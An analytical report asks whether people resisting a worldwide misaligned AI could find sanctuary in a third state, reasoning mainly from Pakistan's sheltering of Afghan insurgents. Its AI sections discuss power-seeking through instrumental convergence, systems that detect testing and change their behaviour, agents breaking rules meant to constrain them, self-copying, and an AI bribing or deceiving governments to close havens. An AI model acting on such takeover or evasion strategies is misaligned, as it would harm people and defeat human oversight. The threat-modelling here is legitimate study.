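# Whether human resistance to a worldwide AI adversary could find sanctuary in any third state

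## What does the question mean?

In the study of insurgency, a sanctuary is territory outside the adversary's control where fighters and leaders can rest, train, organise and resupply. It usually lies across a border. A majority of rebel organisations in civil wars since 1945 operated from neighbouring countries, according to research by the political scientist Idean Salehyan reported in The North Texan, his university's magazine. Afghanistan is among the best-known cases. In the 1980s Pakistan took in the rebels fighting the Soviet army there, along with three million refugees, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. After 2001 Pakistan sheltered the Taliban, who were fighting the United States. Fighters in both wars crossed the border as needed. Neither superpower sent an army into Pakistan to take and hold territory, and both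 eventually withdrew from Afghanistan.

Could people resisting a hostile AI find sanctuary in a third state? Suppose the AI had access to the networks of every country at once. Borders would not stop it, because it would already be present in every country. A government that wanted to shelter the resistance would be sheltering it from an opponent with access to its own telephones and ministry networks.

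Salehyan argues in *Transnational Rebels* that international boundaries limit the strength of states in ordinary wars, so rebels organise across them to escape repression. Salehyan (2010), in *Transnational Insurgencies and the Escalation of Regional Conflict*, explains why a border makes counterinsurgency harder. Under counterinsurgency doctrine, an army should clear an area of insurgents, hold it, and win over the people who live there. Across the border, a strike violates the neighbour's sovereignty and may provoke its army. The pursuing army has no informants or patrols there and knows little of local customs. It also cannot govern the area, so a raid may kill some fighters but leaves the ground to the survivors. Artens (2012), in *Sanctuary State*, adds that a state that sends its army in anyway faces condemnation in international bodies, a possible war between regular armies, and in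 most cases a long and costly occupation.

Some of those obstacles would not apply to an AI. Condemnation would presumably do little to deter a system with no diplomatic standing to lose, and an AI that could read the host's messages would have less need for informants. But governing a hostile population looks hard for anyone, and an AI would need people or machines on the spot to do it. These are inferences, because Salehyan and Artens write only about states.

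Borders also fail fairly often against ordinary armies, and they give rebels little protection unless something enforces them. Salehyan lists 41 pairs of neighbouring states in the 1990s and 2000s in which rebels against one state made extensive use of the other's territory. In 24 of these pairs the two governments threatened or fought each other, in six they cooperated against the rebels, and in 11 they did neither. The count of 24 overstates how often borders failed, since it includes threats and minor skirmishes. But it also includes Rwanda's two invasions of what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and the worst escalations tended to come when a strong state pursued rebels into a weak one.

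### Hosts, patrons and kinds of haven

The host state is the government on whose territory a sanctuary lies. A third state is a government that is neither the resistance nor its adversary and acts for its own ends. A host that is also a third state, as Pakistan was in the Afghan wars, may shelter fighters for reasons that have nothing to do with their cause. A patron is an outside power that supplies the resistance or its host with money, weapons or protection, as the United States did for the Afghan rebels of the 1980s. RAND's *How Insurgencies End*, a study of 89 modern insurgencies, found that the withdrawal of state support cripples an insurgency.

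The Small Wars Journal distinguishes active support, which a state intends, from passive support, where a neighbouring state cannot keep insurgents out. Voluntary sanctuary is shelter that the host chooses to give.

*Disaggregating and Defeating Terrorist Safe Havens* (Arsenault and Bacon, 2014) turns this rough contrast into a typology. The paper is about terrorist groups and is written from the side of a government that wants the havens gone, but the typology applies whether or not a group's cause is just. It defines a haven as a place where a group can train, recruit and raise funds with "relative security or limited fear of counterterrorism action". A remote place where fighters live in constant fear of detection is therefore not a haven. Havens are of three kinds, depending on whether the host lacks the will to expel the group, the capability, or both. Will and capability can vary by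 group and by place, so one country can contain several kinds of haven at once, and in the paper's assessment Pakistan contained all three in 2014.

| Type of haven | Does the host want the group out? | Could the host expel it? | Example in Pakistan, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-sponsored | No | Yes | Afghan Taliban and their allies, the Haqqani Network |
| Government-enabled | No | No | Lashkar-e-Tayyiba, a militant group directed against India |
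| Contested | Yes | No | Pakistani Taliban, who fight the Pakistani state |

The typology has three types rather than four because a host with both the will and the capability to expel a group leaves it no haven. Lashkar-e-Tayyiba's placement is surprising because the Pakistani army had trained and funded the group for years, and its haven was once plainly government-sponsored. Arsenault and Bacon argue that the group then grew so large and so rooted in the country's heartland that the army could no longer remove it by force, even if it wished to.

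To close a government-sponsored haven, an AI adversary need only change the host's mind, through bribes, threats or deception. A host that gives in completely still cannot close an enabled or contested haven. A host's weakness may therefore protect fighters if the host gives in, but it does not protect them from a direct attack. Arsenault and Bacon do not consider AI, so applying their typology to an AI adversary is an inference.

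Three features of Pakistan's position might explain why its shelter lasted, and each is a condition that an AI adversary would test.

The first is a host with its own interest in sheltering fighters. It may keep sheltering them under pressure, but only up to a point. Artens describes an older model that Douglas Anglin and Timothy Shaw based on Zambia's support for insurgents fighting white-ruled Rhodesia and South Africa. When the danger of retaliation rose above what Zambia could accept, it restricted the insurgents, and when the danger fell, it eased the restrictions. Artens objects that the model omits the host's self-interest and the stance of other countries. Yet he knows of no host that put the insurgents' survival before its own. Syria expelled Abdullah Öcalan, the leader of the Kurdistan Workers' Party, under Turkish pressure in 1998.

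The second condition is nuclear deterrence, the threat of retaliation so destructive that an enemy decides not to attack. The third is rough borders, meaning mountains and thinly policed country where an army struggles to follow. Arsenault and Bacon doubt that terrain explains havens, because they think people create and destroy them, not the environment. Plenty of rugged, badly governed places shelter nobody. This suggests that mountains are not sufficient, but they might still help a host that is already willing, and they might help more against an opponent that depends on networks.

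### What a misaligned AI is

In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) count an AI system as aligned, to a first approximation, if it tries to do what its designers or users want. A misaligned AI pursues goals that its makers and users did not intend and would reject, but it need not be malicious. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think the main danger is harm as a by-product, as when a system consumes resources that people need.

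Misalignment could arise from the way developers train these systems. In reinforcement learning, a standard method, the developer rewards behaviour that looks right. The reward is only a stand-in for what the developer wants, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn it. Developers also can't infer much about a system's goals from its good behaviour, because many different goals would produce the same behaviour in training and lead to different behaviour only later. Testing is difficult too, because Rendall and colleagues note that the most advanced systems can frequently tell when they are being tested, and sometimes adapt their behaviour.

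The usual argument that such a system would seek power is called instrumental convergence, and its best-known proponents are Nick Bostrom and Stephen Omohundro. Almost any final goal is easier to reach with more resources, and impossible to reach if someone switches the system off or rewrites the goal first. A system able to plan would therefore have a reason to acquire resources and stop people from interfering, whatever its final goal. If it could push humanity aside with little effort or risk, the same reasoning would favour doing so.

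The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin disputes the last part. As Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung present his view, whether an action promotes a goal depends on how it compares with the alternatives, and grabbing extreme power is not generally better than acquiring a moderate amount, because taking over the world has costs as well as benefits. They reply that the costs would be small for a system vastly superior to its opponents, and that an open-ended goal such as "maximise pleasure" can always use more resources, unlike "have fun tonight".

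The reply depends heavily on the AI winning easily. If a human resistance is still active and looking for somewhere to hide, the AI has not won all that easily, so the drawbacks of fighting that Sharadin describes deserve more weight in this scenario than in the usual one. They might even be reason for the AI to leave a remote refuge alone. But an AI already at war with humans has presumably judged some fighting worthwhile.

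The scenario is hypothetical. No AI system has taken over a country or fought a resistance across several. Rendall and colleagues, who take the danger seriously, say that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, remains only a theoretical possibility. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their own discussion of the objections somewhat speculative and claim only that the argument for power-seeking is credible, not that it is established. Specialists are divided. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. Existing systems provide some evidence, including incidents in 2026 in which AI agents knowingly broke rules meant to constrain them, but none of these incidents amounted to a war. Most of the argument about AI is an inference from actual events in Afghanistan to an opponent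 nobody has faced, and few writers have asked about refuges at all.

### One AI or several

The answer may depend on how many such systems there are. A single AI means one misaligned system, or many copies acting as one, with access to networks in every country. Rendall and colleagues argue that a superintelligent system could easily spread copies of itself through the internet, and that it might become the "hierarch", the one authority standing over all states. A third state would then have no rival great power to turn to for weapons or protection. The AI might also try to win the state over. Rendall and colleagues quote Lukas Gloor, who suggested in 2016 that an AI could send its source code to foreign governments with little to lose and promise to help them dominate the world. If a government accepted, its territory would probably be unsafe for the resistance.

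In a world of rival AI systems, several powerful systems have conflicting goals and none can dominate the rest. This looks more like the Cold War, and a state hosting the resistance might hope that one system would protect it to thwart another. Rendall and colleagues barely discuss this scenario, but they warn that a well-behaved system may not stay that way if it has to compete with powerful misaligned ones.

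The distinction between a single AI and several rival AIs is less clear than the definitions suggest. Nobody knows whether thousands of copies of one AI, in different countries and with different information and tasks, would keep acting together. If they didn't, they would become rivals.

### Four degrees of reach

"Present in every country's networks" could mean anything from reading email to running the army. To make the phrase more definite, this report uses a working scale of four degrees of reach, which does not come from the literature.

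At the lowest degree, an AI can observe people by reading messages, payment records and camera feeds. At the second, it can also disrupt, by cutting electricity, freezing bank accounts or corrupting a ministry's files. At the third, it can direct people and machines, so that officials, hired men, factories or vehicles do what it tells them. At the highest, it can apply physical force by killing or capturing people where they are, or by holding ground. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect that until capable robots exist, an AI would act on the physical world through humans or simple remote-controlled machines such as drones. If so, physical force would for now depend on someone's cooperation or a working radio link.

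An AI could have the lower degrees in a country without the higher ones. Pakistan's government had the legal authority, the army and the files, but Salehyan observes that it was long unable to control its western tribal regions. An AI that took over every computer in Islamabad would have the same weakness. Arsenault and Bacon add that where central government is absent, local authorities usually decide who may stay. Much of what these authorities know and agree on may never enter a network.

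An adversary can ruin a sanctuary without controlling the country it is in. By Arsenault and Bacon's test, a haven lasts only while the people inside feel reasonably safe. They note that targeted strikes can destroy that feeling without any occupation, though imprecise strikes may rally the local population to the group sheltering there. An AI that could watch one valley closely and send an occasional drone might clear it of fighters without governing any of it.

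## Why did Pakistan shelter Afghan insurgents?

Pakistan was a hesitant host when the Soviet army invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. A few weeks later, the CIA judged in *The Afghan Insurgents and Pakistan* (1980) that Pakistani territory was useful to the rebels but not essential, because they held enough ground at home to do without foreign bases. Most of their weapons came from their own stocks or from the Afghan army, through desertion and capture. Pakistan still helped in an important way by giving their families a safe place to live. The rebels could also buy guns from private dealers in the border areas, where many Pakistani laws did not apply. The CIA doubted that the government could end this trade or close the border, so part of the haven did not depend on Pakistan's consent.

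Over the next few years Pakistan deliberately built a much larger operation. Its military intelligence service, Inter-Services Intelligence (ISI), ran the operation under General Akhtar Abdul Rahman, who answered to Pakistan's military ruler, General Mohammad Zia-ul-Haq.

### What the fighters received, and who paid

Pakistan's intelligence service, ISI, set up training camps along the Afghan border, according to The News' *Soviet Afghanistan, and Kashmir*, and seven resistance groups kept their headquarters in the Pakistani city of Peshawar. *Anatomy of a Victory* (Coll, 1992) draws on interviews with Mohammed Yousaf, the Pakistani general who supervised the covert war from 1983 to 1987. By Yousaf's count, arms deliveries rose from 10,000 tons in 1983 to 65,000 tons a year by 1987. Up to 11 ISI teams at a time crossed into Afghanistan with the fighters to supervise attacks. Yousaf had just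 published a memoir and had some reason to play up ISI's role, but Coll reports that more than a dozen senior Western officials confirmed his disclosures.

The United States and Saudi Arabia paid for most of this. The funding started small, as Spiers told the US secretary of state in 1980 in *Briefing Memorandum From the Director of the Bureau of Intelligence and Research*. In July 1979, before the invasion, Washington approved $695,000 for propaganda, cash and non-lethal supplies. It added weapons within days of the invasion, and in February 1980 it authorised more money, which Saudi Arabia was to match.

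According to Walter in *The Afghan Taliban’s Nuclear Umbrella*, the resistance was receiving about $630 million a year by 1987, including Saudi money. MERIP's *The CIA in Afghanistan* (1986) gave lower figures for covert American aid, at $20 to $30 million a year in the early 1980s and $275 million for fiscal 1987. If Saudi Arabia matched each American dollar, the American half of Walter's total would be $315 million, which is closer to MERIP's figure.

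Totals for the whole war are just as rough. Coll's sources put the American contribution at more than $2 billion over the 1980s, and MERIP's *Pakistan After Reagan* (1988) adds another $2 billion from Saudi Arabia, China and the Gulf states. *Afghan Rebel Aid Enriches Generals* (1987), by the newspaper columnists Anderson and Van Atta, gives $3 billion for arms alone, half of it from American taxpayers. These are all outside estimates of a secret budget, but in each of them foreigners paid billions of dollars for a war that Pakistan could not have financed on that scale alone.

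### Why Pakistan took the risk

Pakistan's leaders took the risk of sheltering a neighboring superpower's enemies largely because they feared that doing nothing would be more dangerous. *Pakistan and the Soviet occupation*, an extract in The News from a book by former CIA officer Bruce Riedel, describes the appraisal of the invasion that Zia requested from Akhtar. Akhtar, who had fought in three wars against India, predicted that the Soviets would sooner or later push through the province of Baluchistan to the sea and join with India to destroy Pakistan. He recommended giving the Afghan fighters much more aid to bog the Soviet army down. The generals' belief in this threat mattered more than whether Moscow had any such plan.

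CIA analysts listed similar fears in an assessment that Dawn's *The fragile US-Pakistan relationship during the Soviet war in Afghanistan* (2017) summarises. They said Pakistan also supported the insurgents because doing so gave it a claim on military and financial help from the United States, China, Saudi Arabia and Western Europe.

The order of events suggests that fear led Pakistan to shelter the insurgents before American money did. Zia was asking Washington for guarantees in August 1978, more than a year before the invasion, and by 1979 Pakistan was increasingly tolerant of insurgents on its border, according to the State Department's *Preface* to its published documents on the war. In March 1980 Pakistan flatly rejected an American offer of $400 million, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Pakistan*. CIA analysts thought Zia expected the offer to raise tension with Moscow without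 making Pakistan correspondingly safer.

Pakistan's continued support for the insurgents soon came to depend on American aid, though. In the assessment that Dawn summarises, the analysts wrote that Pakistan regarded American military aid as essential to its Afghan policy. Other CIA analysts warned that without adequate support and security guarantees, Pakistan might reconsider that policy, and under severe pressure might even accept a long-term Soviet presence. According to MERIP, American aid to Pakistan, separate from the money for the fighters, came to $3.2 billion and then a further $4 billion for 1988 to 1993, about half of it for military purchases.

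The war also benefited Zia and his officers at home. According to MERIP, it protected Zia politically during eight years of martial law. By one estimate that Riedel cites, ISI grew from 2,000 staff in 1978 to 40,000 in 1988, which gave it a stake in the war whether or not the war served Pakistan's interest.

### The right temperature

In December 1979 Zia reportedly told Akhtar that the water in Afghanistan "must boil at the right temperature". RealClearWorld's *How Pakistan Conned the West* (2011) places the remark at the end of the meeting at which Pakistan decided on the secret war. According to Riedel in The News, Zia wanted to trap the Soviet army in a guerrilla war without giving Moscow an excuse to invade Pakistan, alone or with India. The fighting therefore had to stay limited, at least at the start.

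In practice this meant withholding things the fighters badly needed. In 1980 they had almost no way to shoot down Soviet helicopters. Egypt donated 15 shoulder-held anti-aircraft launchers, but Spiers reported that Pakistan had still not decided whether to hand them over, because Zia thought they might trigger a sharp Soviet reaction.

Zia was equally strict about secrecy. After American newspapers reported on the programme, he threatened to stop all cooperation if there were more leaks. *Memorandum From Director of Central Intelligence Turner* (Turner, 1980) relays a request from Pakistan's intelligence chief for an American transport plane to carry arms from Karachi, because using Pakistan's own military aircraft would have blown his cover.

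This looks much like the Zambian pattern Artens describes, in which a host tightens its restrictions as the danger of retaliation grows. It also meant that the timing of help did not depend on the fighters' needs.

Pakistan grew less cautious during the war. By the mid-1980s, ISI officers were training Afghans for raids inside the Soviet Union and supplying them with CIA equipment. This alarmed officials in Washington, who blocked the transfer of detailed satellite photographs of Soviet targets. Yousaf complained to Coll that the Americans had "chickened out". Pakistan had become more aggressive than the United States, probably in part because it had received most of the American weapons it had been promised and so had less to fear from a Soviet reprisal.

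### Shelter for the Taliban

Pakistan kept its interest in Afghanistan after the Soviet army left. When the Taliban emerged in 1994, their ranks consisted largely of veterans of the Soviet war and students from religious schools in Pakistan's refugee camps, according to *Open War at the Durand Line* (Jadoon, 2026). Pakistan gave the movement sanctuary, supplies and patronage, and was one of only three countries to recognise its government. After the United States overthrew that government in 2001, the Taliban's leaders moved back across the border into Pakistan.

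*The Insurgent Sanctuary in Pakistan*, a 2018 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the most detailed account of what the insurgents found there. The Taliban's senior leadership council was based in Pakistan. Under it, regional councils in Quetta, Peshawar and North Waziristan coordinated operations in the nearby Afghan provinces. Most foot soldiers lived in Afghanistan, so Pakistan mainly sheltered the leadership. Pakistan's intelligence agency, ISI, supplied money, intelligence and strategic guidance, helped with medical care for wounded fighters, and housed some of the leaders.

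This account rests on interviews with senior Western officials, whose governments had a grievance, and Pakistani officials repeatedly denied it. Jadoon makes the milder claim that "elements within Pakistan" tolerated Taliban networks after 2001. But CSIS also names seven senior leaders who lived in Pakistan, and notes that Pakistan's forces never mounted sustained operations against the Taliban in Baluchistan, although they fought other militants elsewhere. That pattern is hard to explain by weakness alone.

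No superpower paid for the shelter this time. The Taliban drew on foreign donors and the drug trade as well as ISI. The United States was fighting the Taliban but also sending aid to Pakistan. President Trump complained in a tweet that the United States had given Pakistan more than $33 billion over 15 years and got little in return.

Yusuf argued in *Preamble* in 2016 that large sums of American money failed to change Pakistan's policy because nearly every incentive was financial, while Pakistan's concern was India. Washington was building an Afghan army of more than 350,000, and Pakistanis believed this army regarded Pakistan as its main long-term rival. The United States was also making room in Kabul for politicians who were closer to India and more committed to old border disputes with Pakistan. In the CSIS brief, an ISI official says he feared a "double squeeze" by India from both sides.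 Walter adds that a friendly Taliban could obstruct Indian help to separatists in Baluchistan and preserve a refuge for other militants Pakistan supported.

I find Yusuf's explanation persuasive as far as it goes, but it doesn't show that money was irrelevant.

For years Pakistan received the aid and sheltered the Taliban without having to choose between them. China, already its largest arms supplier, was another source of support.

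### The price of a self-interested host

During the Soviet war, Zia and Akhtar insisted that ISI alone deal with the fighters. According to Riedel's extract in The News, Pakistani soldiers did all the training, and ISI selected targets and decided which commanders got aid and how much. Anderson and Van Atta reported that five senior Pakistani officials with their own agenda, and no Americans, decided who received the weapons.

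That agenda favoured Islamist parties. Pakistani generals wanted "strategic depth" against India, meaning a friendly Afghanistan behind them, and they supported the Islamist leaders Gulbuddin Hekmatyar and Burhanuddin Rabbani, according to the National Security Archive. Saudi Arabia also backed the most radical Sunni groups, partly to check Iran, and Bronson quotes the scholar Olivier Roy as saying that ISI and the CIA fully supported this. Afghan commanders with other politics could receive less support even though they were fighting the same enemy. Central control did help the resistance in one way, because the parties feuded constantly and, in Riedel's view, ISI gave them their only unity of command.

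Pakistan also used the war to support a campaign in Indian-controlled Kashmir. It diverted some American aid to the campaign, and from 1983 Kashmiri militants trained in ISI's Afghan camps. American intelligence reports estimated that 20 to 30 per cent of the arms never reached the battlefront, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The CIA's Leaking Pipeline*. Pakistani soldiers and corrupt guerrilla leaders both stole some of them. One American official described the soldiers' share as a kind of commission for transport.

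Pakistan also never broke with the insurgents' enemies. During the Soviet war it held talks with the Afghan government under United Nations sponsorship, and some of Zia's officials wanted to appease Moscow. After 2001 it was formally an American ally, let American supplies cross its territory, and sent its army into the tribal areas to support the American campaign. Yusuf notes that these operations became the rallying cry for the Pakistani Taliban's revolt against the state. Pakistan concluded that it had already done too much for the Americans, which made it even less willing to move against the Afghan Taliban.

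Sheltering the Afghan Taliban did not win Pakistan their lasting friendship either. In February 2026 Pakistan bombed military sites in Kabul and Kandahar and declared "open war" on the Taliban government, which it accused of harbouring the Pakistani Taliban. By then, as Jadoon describes, the Afghan Taliban had been growing closer to India, which Pakistan had spent decades trying to prevent.

### Iran as a second host

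Iran, on Afghanistan's western border, also took in Afghan refugees and backed fighters it chose itself. Bronson describes how in the 1980s it helped Afghan Shia, many of whom were inspired by the Iranian revolution. Its motives were religious kinship and influence, while Pakistan's mostly concerned India. By 2016 Iran had reportedly softened towards the Taliban, a Sunni movement, because it was much more worried about the Afghan branch of Islamic State.

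A host can find it harder to turn on insurgents who have another country to go to. Yusuf thought the Taliban's new options in Iran and Russia would make Pakistan less likely to test its leverage over them.

### What a host needs

Pakistan sheltered the Taliban mainly because it feared India, and the Americans could not buy it off because they would not give it what it wanted against India. Pakistan's record suggests that a host needs to gain something from giving shelter, and the most durable gain was weakening a rival, which need not be the power the insurgents are fighting. A government might therefore take in people resisting an AI for reasons that have little to do with AI, such as gaining an advantage over a neighbour.

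A superpower patron mattered more to Pakistan in the Soviet war than in the American one. With a hostile Soviet army on its border, Pakistan wanted weapons and guarantees before it would take large risks. After 2001 it sheltered the Taliban without such a patron, when its opponent, the United States, was distant and needed its cooperation. One country's conduct in two wars is weak evidence for a general rule, especially since Pakistan's rivalry with India figured in both. But in both wars, Pakistan could seek arms and support from at least one great power other than the one the insurgents were fighting.

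## What kept the Afghan sanctuaries from being destroyed?

Pakistan had reasons to shelter Afghan fighters, but those reasons could not have protected the sanctuaries from an invading army. An enemy can destroy a sanctuary by occupying it, by striking so often that nobody there feels safe, or by getting the host to expel the fighters. The Soviet Union and the United States each tried limited strikes and limited pressure on Pakistan, but neither tried to occupy the sanctuaries.

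### Moscow and a host without a bomb

Pakistan's nuclear weapons cannot explain why the Soviet Union did not invade it during the first half of the Soviet war in Afghanistan. Pakistan decided to start a secret weapons programme in January 1972, but by Walter's dates it could not have set off a nuclear explosion until 1984 or 1985, and it did not test a weapon until May 1998. Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, so they were next door to a Pakistan without nuclear weapons for about five years.

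Moscow put military and diplomatic pressure on Pakistan. Soviet and Afghan government aircraft bombed villages and refugee camps on the Pakistani side of the border, and the KGB-trained Afghan secret police planted bombs in Pakistani cities. These attacks were at their worst around 1986 and 1987, when Pakistan probably could have built a nuclear weapon. If this capability deterred anything, it did not deter attacks of that size. In the Geneva accords of April 1988, Pakistan promised not to let anyone use its territory against the Afghan government, but it kept supplying the fighters.

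Something else must have held the Soviet army back, at least until the mid-1980s, and American backing is one possible reason. After the invasion Washington reaffirmed a 1959 agreement to help Pakistan against communist aggression, and in January 1980 President Carter said that the United States would use force to keep outside powers from controlling the Persian Gulf. A Soviet drive through Baluchistan to the sea, which Pakistan's generals feared, would have come very close to the kind of move Carter had warned against. The risk of war with the United States could therefore have deterred Moscow. American weapons can't have done so at first, because Pakistan turned down Washington's aid offer in March 1980 and Moscow still did not attack.

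The Soviet Union may also have held back because invading Pakistan was too large a task. A Soviet force of roughly 100,000 was failing to control Afghanistan, and Pakistan had several times Afghanistan's population and a large regular army. Pakistan's caution must also have helped, since Zia kept the fighting below the level he thought would provoke an invasion. The dates rule out the bomb as the main reason in the early years, but they don't show how much each of the other reasons mattered.

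### What Pakistan's arsenal did and did not prevent

Pakistan had openly been a nuclear power for three years when the United States overthrew the Taliban in 2001. Walter argues that the Taliban were living under a Pakistani "nuclear umbrella", and that this is why American troops never crossed the border in force. The United States had sent armies into North Korea, Cambodia and Iraq in earlier limited wars, and none of the three had nuclear weapons.

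His comparison is weakened by the fact that only Cambodia was a third state sheltering somebody else's fighters. North Korea and Iraq were the enemy. Other hosts have also escaped invasion without nuclear weapons, including Syria and Iran during the American war in Iraq. Insurgents in Iraq moved men and supplies through Syria, but RAND judged that a raid on Syria or Iran large enough to deny them sanctuary would have widened the war and undermined American aims in the region.

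Tunisia is an even clearer case. It was small and weak, but it had a good deal of protection because France cared what other countries thought. Around 20,000 Algerian guerrillas were based in Tunis during their war of independence against France, according to CSIS. In 1958 the French air force bombed a single guerrilla base just inside Tunisia, at Sakiet Sidi Youssef, and caused an international scandal. CSIS quotes Laqueur, a historian of guerrilla warfare, who thought a massive attack was "altogether unthinkable" for a French government that had to worry about world opinion.

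Pakistan's nuclear arsenal also did not stop the United States from repeatedly attacking targets on its territory. From 2004 to 2018 American drones carried out roughly 400 strikes in Pakistan, nearly all of them in the tribal areas along the border. Pakistani officials privately agreed to many of the early strikes while condemning them in public. On 2 May 2011, without telling Pakistan, the United States flew commandos by helicopter to Abbottabad, a garrison town deep inside the country, where they killed Osama bin Laden near the national military academy. Pakistan protested and cut back its cooperation, but nobody expected it to answer a raid lasting less than an hour with a nuclear weapon, and the Americans had evidently counted on that.

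The strikes mostly missed the part of the sanctuary most important to the Afghan Taliban. Their leadership council met in and around Quetta, in Baluchistan, and Pakistan would not accept drones there. In May 2016, however, a drone killed the Taliban's leader, Akhtar Mansour, on a road in the province. The movement named a successor within days. RAND had observed in 2010 that the Taliban quickly replaced the leaders they lost, and it doubted that remote strikes on the tribal areas could close a sanctuary. In 2018, seventeen years into the war, CSIS was still saying that Washington should be prepared to attack the Taliban in Pakistan.

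Pakistan's nuclear weapons may well have ruled out an American occupation, but Washington had other reasons not to want one. It would have been fighting a country far larger than Afghanistan, which it was already struggling to hold, and a war that broke up the Pakistani state could have left nobody reliable in charge of the warheads. Even the fairly hawkish CSIS list does not include an invasion. The American war is therefore consistent with Walter's argument but is a weak test of it.

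### The road from Karachi

The United States also needed Pakistan. Afghanistan has no coast, and for most of the war the cheapest way to supply a Western army there was to land goods at Karachi and truck them over the border passes. American aircraft crossed Pakistani airspace too. A route through Iran was politically impossible.

Pakistan used this leverage in November 2011, after American aircraft killed 24 of its soldiers at two border posts. It closed the roads to NATO supplies and ordered the Americans out of an air base they had used for drones. The coalition sent its goods through Russia and Central Asia instead, which was slower and cost far more. The roads stayed shut for about seven months, until the American secretary of state said the United States was sorry for the deaths.

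The adversary's dependence on the host was therefore a fourth protection, alongside the host's interests, its nuclear weapons and the rough borders. Dependence was more practical for everyday use than the arsenal, because a host can close a road over a fairly small grievance, for a day or a year, and then reopen it, whereas a nuclear threat is believable only when the stakes are enormous. It also discouraged Washington from escalating, because any serious attack on the Quetta leadership would have put the supply line at risk.

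Pakistan's leverage had limits. Drone strikes resumed in January 2012, while the roads were still closed, and the coalition managed without Pakistan for probably longer than Islamabad had hoped. Pakistan also wanted the roads open, because it earned American money from the arrangement. Dependence weakens as the adversary finds alternatives, so CSIS advised Washington in 2018 to keep developing routes through countries such as Uzbekistan. But in the same brief, CSIS called Pakistan "essential in reaching a political resolution" with the Taliban, so the United States would have needed Pakistani cooperation even if all its supplies had come from the north.

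The Soviet Union had no such problem, since it supplied its army across its own border with Afghanistan. Dependence therefore explains part of American restraint but none of Soviet restraint. By analogy, dependence would restrain an AI only if it needed something inside the host's borders, such as power stations, factories or skilled people, that it could not easily get elsewhere.

### When Pakistan became the attacker

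By 2025 the positions had reversed. The Afghan Taliban governed Afghanistan, and Pakistan accused them of sheltering their allies, the Pakistani Taliban. The border and the mountains were the same, but the new host had no nuclear weapons, very little air defense, and no patron willing to fight for it.

On 9 October 2025 explosions hit Kabul, and the Taliban blamed Pakistan. Border fighting followed until Qatar and Turkey mediated a ceasefire on 19 October. Pakistan said it had lost 23 soldiers and killed more than 200 Taliban and allied fighters, while the Taliban claimed to have killed 58 Pakistani soldiers. Pakistan carried out air raids on Kabul and Kandahar during the "open war" of February 2026.

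The raids resumed in June. Pakistan said it had killed 26 militants, and the Taliban reported at least 13 dead, 11 of them children, according to CBS News' *Pakistani airstrikes kill at least 13 in Afghanistan, Taliban says* (2026). Pakistan struck again at the end of the month, after militants attacked a paramilitary headquarters in Karachi. Pakistan Telegraph's *Pakistani air strikes kill 36 civilians and injure 163 in Afghanistan* reports the Taliban's claim that 28 of the 36 dead were villagers who had gathered to rescue victims of an earlier bomb.

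A calmer summer ended on 21 September, when Pakistan said its jets had killed 28 militants and Kabul said three people had died (The New Indian Express, *Pakistan says airstrikes target militant hideouts in Afghanistan, killing 28*, 2026). On 1 October, strikes hit three houses in Kunar and Helmand provinces. The Taliban said nine people died, including women and children, while Pakistan said it had killed 22 "terrorists" (Al-Monitor, *Pakistani airstrikes kill nine in Afghanistan, Taliban say*, 2026).

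In late October the two armies fought at Angoor Adda on the border, and each accused the other of starting the fighting, according to Hindustan Times' *US' Marco Rubio flags Pakistan's concerns over ‘terror attacks from Afghanistan’*. They clashed again on 1 November. On 1 December a small drone injured four traffic policemen in Pakistan's Khyber district, and Khaama Press' *Drone Attack Injures Four Police Officers in Pakistan's Khyber* (2026) notes that the authorities had not said who sent it or from where. Pakistan counts nearly all the casualties of its air strikes as militants, while the Taliban count them as largely civilians, so their figures can't simply be averaged.

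At first sight the reversal supports Walter. A host with no bomb had its capital attacked from the air, and neither superpower ever did that to Islamabad. But several other things changed at the same time:

- Pakistan is next door and flies from its own bases. It needs no Afghan road, while Afghanistan has long relied on Pakistani ports for much of its trade, so the dependence runs the other way.
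- Pakistan's jets face almost no opposition. The Pakistani air force of the 1980s could shoot down intruders, and did.
- The Pakistani Taliban attack Pakistan's own cities and soldiers at home. The Afghan Taliban fought Americans in Afghanistan, not in America, so Washington had less at stake.

Any of these could explain the bombing, even if Afghanistan's lack of nuclear warheads played no part. The Taliban's behaviour also fits poorly with a simple nuclear explanation. In June their defence ministry said that Afghan forces had carried out "air strikes" on militant hideouts in two Pakistani provinces, according to Daily Maverick's *Afghan forces struck militant hideouts in Pakistan, Taliban says* (2026). If the claim is true, Pakistan's arsenal did not deter even a much weaker neighbour from a limited attack.

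The mountains did not keep Pakistan's jets out, but they may have helped deter an occupation. Pakistan has not tried to occupy eastern Afghanistan, even though it controls the air and Afghanistan has no nuclear weapons, and hostile mountain country is hard for any army to hold. In RAND's figures, however, terrain made only a modest difference. Insurgents won 19 of the 54 wars in difficult terrain and 7 of the 35 in easier terrain, and RAND thought the difference might not be significant.

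### Bombing has not closed the Afghan haven

Many leaders and fighters of the Pakistani Taliban are still believed to operate from Afghanistan, according to Boston 25 News' *Pakistan's army says it killed 74 militants in raids on their hideouts* (2026), an Associated Press report from mid-November. The Afghan government denies backing them. Later that month, Afghan foreign minister Amir Khan Muttaqi said that no talks with Pakistan were under way and that Afghans do not give in to pressure, according to Al-Manar's *وزير الخارجية الأفغاني*.

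Counts of militant attacks are a poor measure of whether the strikes are working. Pakistan suffered 225 attacks in September, its worst month in 12 years, according to Pajhwok Afghan News' *Armed attacks in Pakistan reach 12-year high in September* (2026). The monthly total fell to 154 in October and 135 in November, but this is weak evidence that the September and October air strikes helped. Figures in Arab News' *Militant attacks decline in Pakistan in November but quadcopter attacks surge* (2026) show that the whole of November's fall came from Balochistan, where separatists are fighting a largely different war. Attacks rose by 12 per cent in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, the north-western province where the Pakistani Taliban are strongest.

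The same problem affects claims that things are getting worse. Deaths from violence rose by 83 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, but The Express Tribune's *A surging insurgency* (2026) puts the centre of the rise in Balochistan, where deaths rose from 265 to 829. Pakistan says that Afghanistan and India back the separatists as well, and both deny it. Even so, more than a year of intermittent bombing has not emptied the haven or visibly changed the host's mind.

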